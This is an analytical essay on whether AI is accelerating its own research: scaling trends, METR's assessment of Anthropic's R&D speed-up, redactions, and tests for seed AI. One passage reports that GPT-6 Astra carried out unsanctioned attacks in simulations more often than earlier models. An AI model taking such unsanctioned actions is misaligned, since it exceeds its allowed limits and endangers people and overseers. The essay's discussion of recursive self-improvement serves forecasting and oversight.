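Extending the old line from February 2025 would have given a score of about 145 in September 2026. The line for reasoning models, which Epoch fitted to models released up to June, gave 165.3 for 3 September. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports its score as 166. This is a modest success for the trend, because the forecast covered three months and its 90% range, 162.0 to 170.8, would also have included a model no better than June's leader, which scored 162.5.

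Higher scores also partly reflect higher spending. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models.

METR uses a measure closer to real work, the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person needs. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can tell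 from the lack of higher readings whether progress has slowed.

Sixteen hours is still short for research. Ord has suggested that agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 0.5^10, or 0.1%, chance of completing a month's work (about 160 hours). For a 50% chance, the horizon would have to double a little more than three times, which would take about 10 months at the rate since 2024, or 21 months at the longer-run rate. But METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and an agent that can work on those for a month might still choose poor research questions.

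### How much of the progress came from scale

If larger training runs produced most of the progress, that supports the scaling view, but it also means that better algorithms, which an automated researcher would produce, contributed less. One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other research, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that some apparent progress in algorithms is due to more computation.

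Byrnes discussed this result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual method would show a tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had invented anything. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for training it, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Other gains came from better data, handling longer texts, and fitting programs to particular chips. The last of these is limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

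Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600 times. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 might come from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware, and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. He also notes that he has never trained an LLM.

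His account leaves out reinforcement learning, because he doesn't think efficiency is the right way to measure it. A reader of the post's earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, disagreed, arguing that if reinforcement learning lets a small model do what previously took a much larger one, it has saved computation like any other improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes reinforcement learning and estimates that the computation needed to catch up with an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. However, catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers without counting the computation used to train the large one.

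Byrnes thinks the same history shows that developers quickly get close to the best efficiency their method allows, so the people who find the new algorithm he envisions would soon do the same. He rightly calls this weak evidence, since slow progress could equally mean that large improvements exist but are hard to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that algorithms that work better at scale could be used to argue for or against an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

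### Data, chips and power

The scaling view needs the inputs to last until AI can do the research. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, allowing for some repetition. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so by Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter

C ≈ 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

With D at 300 trillion, C is about 2.7 × 10²⁸, roughly 1,350 times the computation used for GPT-4. Beyond that, developers would have to depart from the ratio or find other data. They already do both, and the other data include images, recordings, text written by models, and problems for reinforcement learning. A smaller model can learn a lot from text written by other models, but as Zenil and colleagues showed, a model that learns only from its own output needs some outside check.

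Epoch estimated in the same year that chips and electricity would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4's. That is about the same step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If Kaplan and colleagues' formula held that far, it would reduce prediction error by 37%. So physical limits need not stop scaling this decade, but they will probably slow it afterwards. A budget that quadruples every year grows a thousandfold in five years, while chips get cheaper by only about 30% a year, according to the figure Byrnes cites.

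If scaling ever produces an AI that can take over AI research, it will most likely do so within the next several years. If it has not done so by then, progress will have to come increasingly from new ideas and human researchers.

### Sutskever's and Sutton's doubts

Some of the people most associated with scaling now doubt that it is enough. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and led much of its early work on large models, said at a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more text would end, because there is only one internet. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. His company competes with richer ones by looking for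 new ideas, so he has an interest in scaling not being enough, but the difference he describes between models and people is real.

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that LLMs were a dead end. He argued that they learn what people would say and have no goal in the world that would let them find out whether they were right. This is largely consistent with "The Bitter Lesson", which warned against building human knowledge into AI, because an LLM gets most of its ability from human knowledge written down as text. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another example of his lesson.

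In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 76% of the researchers who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The ECI has kept rising at the same rate since then, which is evidence against the view that progress would stall. But Sutskever and Sutton were talking about how models learn, and a model can score higher on benchmarks while still needing thousands of times as much practice as a person.

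### How much a method can change

Reasoning models can be evidence for or against the scaling view, depending on what "present methods" means. If it means training larger networks to predict more text, the view has already done badly, since the fastest progress came after developers added other methods. If it means whatever AI companies are doing at the time, no discovery could refute the view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that people who expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence agree that the algorithms may change a great deal on the way, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

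Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts the question better. It arranges AI methods in a family tree and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. This avoids having to decide exactly when an improved LLM becomes a new kind of AI. All chatbots descend from the transformer. LeCun expects the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI to be deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

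But we have to compare measurements to learn how much of what we know about LLMs will still apply, because ancestry doesn't tell us. Diffusion language models produce a text by repeatedly filling in and revising it, whereas an ordinary LLM writes from beginning to end. Yet *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that their best size and amount of data grow with computation at the same rates that Hoffmann and colleagues found for ordinary LLMs, though they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for a given amount of computation. Someone who knew only about ordinary LLMs could therefore have predicted a good deal about diffusion models.

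Reasoning models use the same networks as earlier LLMs, but when they appeared, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise more than twice as fast. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier trend. A self-improving AI could likewise be developed directly from today's LLMs and still improve at a rate that nobody could predict from their past progress.

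## Whether AI is already speeding up AI development

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first signs will be inside the companies that build it. These companies publish figures of several kinds:

- how much of the company's code AI writes;
- how much of its research AI leads;
- how well AI does on one fixed research task;
- how fast the company's models are improving, and how much of that speed is due to AI.

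Only the last would show that AI development has become faster. It is also by far the hardest to measure, and until November 2026 the public had little evidence of it except what the companies chose to disclose.

### Code that Claude writes

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had from 2021 to 2025. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of the document, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they include scripts and experimental code.

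These figures imply that most of Claude's code is extra code. Suppose an engineer used to ship one unit of code a day and now ships eight, of which Claude writes at least 6.4. At most one of Claude's units replaces code the engineer used to write, so at least 5.4 are code that nobody would have written before. Some of this code is clearly useful. gentic.news gives the example of more than 800 fixes that made errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousand times rarer. But fixing errors for customers doesn't improve the next model.

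Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest. In one simple model of this kind, code and other work count equally:

research output = code^(1/2) × other work^(1/2)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/2), or about 2.8. Kwa reports that in every model he considered, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

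The gain might be much smaller if other work were a strict bottleneck, meaning that each piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. But Kwa points out that a strict bottleneck would also limit how much code people write. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the time for other work, so researchers would have a use for only twice as much code. Anthropic reported eight times as much. Either the bottleneck is not strict, or coding used to take far more than half the time, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

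The last possibility is the weak point of the argument, because Kwa assumes that a line of code today is as good and concise as one written before 2025. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa also says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Even if his conclusion is right, it is about researchers, and research also needs chips. Ho and Whitfill's formula counts chips as two thirds of research effort, so researchers who get 2.8 times as much done on the same chips multiply total effort by only 2.8^(1/3), or about 1.4.

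### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a measure more relevant to a seed AI. By the company's estimate, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

This share can rise a lot without anyone's research getting faster. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month, and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. Claude's share is 35 of 135, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as before. We also can't tell from the share whether Claude led the experiments that mattered most.

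Benjamin Todd, who writes about trends in AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation might be close by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this as one of several methods that give similar dates. But Todd extrapolated a long way from a few months of data, and the last tasks AI takes over will probably be the ones it does worst, so the curve could easily flatten before it reaches 100%.

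OpenAI makes a comparable claim. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. However, the news site Help Net Security reported that people had still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

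The writer Ramez Naam is less impressed, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If so, its models may have become better at well-defined tasks without becoming much better at the research the company actually does. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a similar weakness, since they did all of the engineering but wrote papers that the graders rejected.

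### A 52-fold gain on one task

Anthropic also tests its models on the fixed task of making a piece of training code run faster. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast.

Because the task stays the same, this is a fair way to compare models, and the improvement is very large. But it is easy to misread the 52 as the speed of research, when it is only the speed at which one program runs. Suppose a research project takes 50 days. For 10 of them the computers are running this program, and the other 40 go on choosing ideas, writing other code, waiting for larger training runs and working out what the results mean (the figures are invented). Making the program 52 times as fast cuts the 10 days to less than five hours. The project is then faster by a factor of

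50 ÷ (40 + 10 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.24

If the program had become infinitely fast, the whole project would have gone 1.25 times as fast. For the project to go twice as fast, the program would have had to take up about 51% of the time originally.

The program was also inefficient to begin with, since code that can become 52 times as fast on the same computer was running at no more than 2% of the speed it could have reached. Engineers have presumably put much more work into the code that trains Anthropic's best models, so there should be much less to gain there.

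However, researchers may not keep doing the same projects in the same way, as the example assumes. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, according to one Anthropic researcher, some experiments were never run in the past because programming a single idea could take up to two days, and staff now run many more with AI's help. If a few of those extra experiments lead to something important, faster coding could help considerably more than the example's arithmetic suggests. Finding out how much it helps requires looking at how fast the models themselves are improving.

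### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to do this with Anthropic's cooperation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

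In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence comes mostly from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method was roughly this:

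1. Take the AECI score of each Anthropic model, including models that the company never released.
2. Date the unreleased models by the day on which most employees could use them, so that they fit on the same timeline as the others.
3. Estimate how fast scores rose before October 2025 and how fast they rose afterwards.
4. Divide the later rate by the earlier one.

Anthropic's rate of progress was an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

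The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on the date chosen for the change. When Anthropic made a similar estimate for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it got a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. With so few models after the change, a single good one can make the new trend look very steep. By October there were more models, and they made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

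### Why the public trend looks steadier

Epoch's own index has risen at a fairly constant rate since reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's shows a doubling. The two indices measure slightly different things. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which the model acts over many steps), while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the higher end. He thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. That is reasonable, but AI companies also train their models hardest on this kind of work, so rapid gains there might not extend to the rest of research.

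Another reason is that METR could see unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that are not yet out. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress.

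METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers, and the factor fell to 1.4. It offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate how good they were, which would make the later rise look too steep and the estimate of 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In either case, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the estimate too high.

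All of these figures describe tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. It says that progress on gradable tasks may overstate progress in general, but that growth in the AECI has also sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, METR had given the company a report of about 100 pages. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, which according to Bot Mutiny included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the conclusion, and METR says they have to rely on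 its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. This is a good reason for secrecy if METR found something that makes AI research much faster. It also suits Anthropic commercially, because the company has competitors and a stock market listing planned for the same month.

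Readers cannot see all the evidence, so the weight they give METR's conclusion depends on how much they trust METR. METR disclosed a small conflict of interest. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

METR's conclusion deserves more weight because its staff did not expect it. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computation. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. But the staff also say that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, so it can't have been decisive.

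### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's models could be improving faster for reasons other than AI doing research. The company might have bought more computation, hired more people or had some good ideas.

METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up. Anthropic's training computation kept growing, but no faster than before, which would only sustain the old rate of progress. Hiring is harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

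METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster progress began. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80%. The estimate is subjective, and METR stresses its uncertainty.

The employees themselves perceive a much larger effect. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among 130 of them was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, the average for the best internal model was about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

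METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and has been sceptical of such figures for some time. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge the help they get from AI.

Experiments on this have problems too. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 47 new developers and found an effect of about 4% on their speed, with a confidence interval that included zero. METR thinks AI probably did make developers faster by then. The study may have lacked the developers and tasks that AI helps most, in which case it would have missed much of the gain.

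Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, research effort on the same chips would rise by a factor of only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, under the formula above, in which chips count for two thirds of the effort. The figure would therefore not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. The staff's enthusiasm and METR's estimate are thus easier to reconcile than they look, although nobody knows whether the formula describes Anthropic.

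### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In September, according to thezvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than less than 2.

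The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

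Part of the difference between Anthropic's figures and METR's comes from timing. The August report dealt with the models of mid-July, and METR's estimate is for October, after newer models had appeared. The rest may come from what each is counting. METR's factor of two is the acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic was asking how much faster AI made its research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of

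1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

On METR's best guesses, the part due to AI was still slightly below 2 in October. It would be about 1.2 if the overall factor is 1.3, and 2.6 if the overall factor is 3. The available figures leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the policy and her colleagues' report, thought it already had. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

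### Whether the speed-up is a loop

AI can double a company's research speed without creating a self-improving loop. If research runs at 2 times its old speed with this year's models, 2.1 times with next year's and 2.15 times with the following year's, AI has given the company a large but limited boost. If the figures are instead 2, 3 and 5, each generation of models speeds up work on its successor much more than the previous generation did, which is what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

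METR's findings favour the second pattern but don't establish it. AI's share of the acceleration seems to have grown during the year, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It also found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that looked likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its latest view.

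thezvi takes the absence of clear bottlenecks much more seriously, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation really is naive. It relies on about a year of data from a single company, in which hiring and other causes apparently contributed a good deal at the start.

People were also still doing the most important parts of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself. But researchers described "signs of life" in this area, which suggested that AI might soon begin to do so.

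## Which observations would settle the question

If Anthropic announced next year that its models had made every research decision behind their successor, believers in scaling would say they had expected it. Byrnes might reply that the successor was just another LLM, and someone who thinks improvements soon run out would ask how good the next generation was. Few of the people who disagree have said what they expect to happen, and until they do, an announcement like this can settle little.

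### Tests that people named in advance

Ruthenis described the most detailed test, in which an AI has to derive new mathematics to finish a program. AIs would have to pass it routinely, with about as little help as GPT-4 needed to write a graduate-level essay, and in so many fields that it would be easier to list the ones where they failed. Otherwise an AI might pass because of some peculiarity of one field, or because somebody had tailored the task to the AI.

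Ruthenis also asked who picks out the good results. If trillions of people read the output of a program that prints random text, and published only what made sense, they would eventually publish an important proof, but the credit would belong to the readers. Ruthenis thought discoveries made with LLMs would be broadly similar, though they would take far fewer tries. This objection has less force against AlphaEvolve, which selected its results automatically using a scoring program that people wrote.

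One reader objected that hardly anyone could pass Ruthenis's test without help. If people have some general ability that LLMs lack, it should also show up in everyday thinking, where it would be easier to test. Another reader expected AIs to do such work in a few fields, and in private, well before this was widely known. Both objections are good. Passing the test would be strong evidence against Ruthenis's view, but failing it would be very weak evidence for it, and anyone who waits for an AI to pass before changing their mind will change it late.

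Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to name a test, and found it frustrating when someone asked what an LLM could do within three years that would change his mind. He cares about understanding, which he can't yet define, and an LLM might draw a particular inference or make a particular analogy without it. Even a new and useful mathematical definition might not impress him, because a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be new and useful. He would be impressed if an LLM were the first to come up with something like the standard notion of curvature.

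His reason is sound, since people have often named a task as a sign of intelligence and then watched a program do it unintelligently. But it is hard to correct a view that no single observation can count against. He does accept a test based on many observations, in which an AI would have to match a human scientist's output of new concepts. He also now expects LLMs to form some new concepts in a limited way, so a handful would no longer surprise him much.

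In a discussion with Byrnes, a reader who disagreed with him said he did not know what could serve as a crux, a point that would change his mind if it turned out differently. He could find no argument that made him confident that LLMs would fail. He thought an LLM trained with 10²⁹ operations, about 5,000 times as many as GPT-4, might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes but still just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within a year or two. In his view, nobody could know which way the experiment would go before someone ran it.

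Byrnes did not offer a crux either. He complained that the question of whether LLMs will lead to AGI takes over too many conversations, and he avoids arguing about it partly because he worries that the details could help someone build a dangerous AI. He said he expected LLMs to level off first, "but, well, who knows". He was more confident in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he said that LLMs will never reach superintelligence.

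Soares faced a similar demand over a different prediction, that AI would become an agent with goals. Critics said LLMs had turned out not to want things very much, and asked when people who had expected otherwise would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that AI was also still bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering. If wanting things and being able to carry out long projects go together, the absence of wanting in 2023 was no evidence against his prediction.

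One critic answered that he would like to see this turned into actual predictions. It does imply that models should behave more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks. The time horizons METR measures have since grown a great deal, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding fits the prediction, but flaws in Astra's training could also explain it. The prediction is also about what a seed AI would be like, not whether LLMs will lead to one.

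### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a long argument in November 2021 and looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They found only one that would be settled soon. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which some of the world's best school students work on six hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

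They bet credit as forecasters instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit,

because he had thought the event twice as probable. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental LLM had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

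Christiano had written beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would move less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Both LLMs that won gold failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest of the year by the rule he had set.

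The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) added little to what people already knew about LLMs. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, gave the five problems that the LLMs solved difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a rating of 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest had no problem in the range where a success would have shown something new. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that the gold medals were mainly a sign of greater reliability, because each model got only one try and made no logical mistakes in its five solutions.

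Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had made this point before the contest, warning that even gold for AlphaProof might show nothing if no problem required much creativity. But Epoch AI was asking what the July 2025 results would add to what people already knew about AI's abilities that spring. The result was still a surprise relative to Christiano's forecast, which he had made over three years earlier.

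Yudkowsky's win in his bet with Christiano is only weak evidence for the path to seed AI through LLMs, and even weaker evidence about how powerful a seed AI would be. The bet was about when AI would be good at one kind of mathematics, and someone who thinks deep learning lacks a core algorithm could still have expected a gold medal by 2025. Christiano wrote that the result would not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", partly because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems. That is hard to reconcile with his plan to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. After the bet ended, one reader admitted to having lost track of what the two had disagreed about.

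The discussion of the terms also shows how hard it is to write a good test. A reader pointed out that a program could solve one of the hardest problems of 2005 in a single line if someone had already given it a suitable tool. A jury member from another olympiad added that juries don't care whether a problem can be solved by brute calculation, as long as good contestants could not do it in time. An AI might therefore have won gold with little of the ability the contest measures in people.

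### What each position makes unlikely

The positions on seed AI do have consequences that we could check, even where their supporters haven't named a test:

- If trained networks can't redesign themselves, no LLM will keep improving by editing its own weights. Fan and colleagues' model started each session from its original weights, so nobody knows whether its gains would add up. The Rio Times reports that a session takes one graphics chip a few hours, so it would be cheap to start each session from the result of the last one and find out.
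- If deep learning lacks a core algorithm, no LLM will spend months building new concepts on top of its own earlier ones, and none will direct an AI company's research through several generations of models.
- If LLMs can find the missing algorithm, their research judgement should improve along with their engineering. It would be surprising if agents several generations from now still gave up on good ideas after one failed test, as they did in the shadow evaluations.
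- If present trends can't show what happens once AI improves itself, progress should leave the old curve after AI takes over the research. Several generations of AI-run research that merely continued the curve would count heavily against this view. Hardly anything that happens earlier could.
- If scaling present methods is enough, LLMs should not stall while developers keep adding computation and data, and nobody with a few chips and a new idea should overtake them.

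The table compares six possible observations with the three positions that disagree most about the path. The judgements in it are rough.

| Observation | Deep learning lacks a core algorithm, and people will find it | LLMs will find the missing algorithm | Scaling is enough | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM-based system makes all the research decisions behind a clearly better model | Very unlikely | Likely | Expected | Path |
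| An LLM-based system discovers a learning algorithm that overtakes LLMs | Unlikely | Expected | Possible | Path |
| People discover an algorithm that overtakes LLMs on a few chips | Expected | Possible | Very unlikely | Path; also power, if superintelligence soon follows |
| LLMs stop improving although computation keeps growing | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Path |
| AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and equal gains take less and less time | Not with LLMs | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Power |
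| AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and equal gains take more and more time | Not with LLMs | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Power |

The strongest evidence against the scaling view would be a small system that overtook LLMs. The absence of such a system would be only weak evidence against Byrnes's view for a long time, because he expects the discovery to take 5 to 25 years. A plateau in LLM progress would also be evidence against the scaling view. Byrnes no longer predicts a plateau on benchmarks, though, so continued progress on them is not much evidence against him. Progress on work that takes months and requires new concepts would be stronger evidence.

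The last two observations are the best evidence about power, and we can't make them until AI does all the research. Before then, the two cases may look alike. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. In their report on it, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways in which it could go:

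- AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement helps with the next, and progress explodes.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but the improvements are too small to keep the process going, and it fizzles out.
- AI speeds up some of the work, while tasks it can't do hold back the rest.
- AI takes over old tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

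AI's share of research rises at first in all four possibilities, so an early rise doesn't distinguish between them. How human researchers spend their time may be more useful evidence. If they keep moving on to new kinds of work that AI can't do, the last possibility becomes more likely. If they increasingly have nothing to add, one of the first two becomes more likely, but we still wouldn't know which.

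### An update with numbers

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that deep learning will lead to a seed AI (H₁) and that it won't (H₂). They then make two observations, with these invented probabilities:

| Observation | Probability under H₁ | Probability under H₂ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2026, experts reject the research papers that AI agents write | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| By 2030, an LLM-based system makes all the research decisions behind a clearly better model | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.33 |

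If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, the new odds are

1 × 0.75 × 3.33 ≈ 2.5,

or 2.5 to 1 in favour of H₁, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. The success outweighs the failure because rejected papers in 2026 are fairly likely under both hypotheses, while the success would be quite surprising under H₂.

But the observations may not be independent. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed as researchers but did all the engineering. Someone who knows this might conclude that AI could produce a better model by trial and error alone, even if deep learning never leads to a seed AI. The second observation would then be less surprising under H₂. If its probability rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the ratio falls from 3.33 to 2 and the final odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of only 60%.

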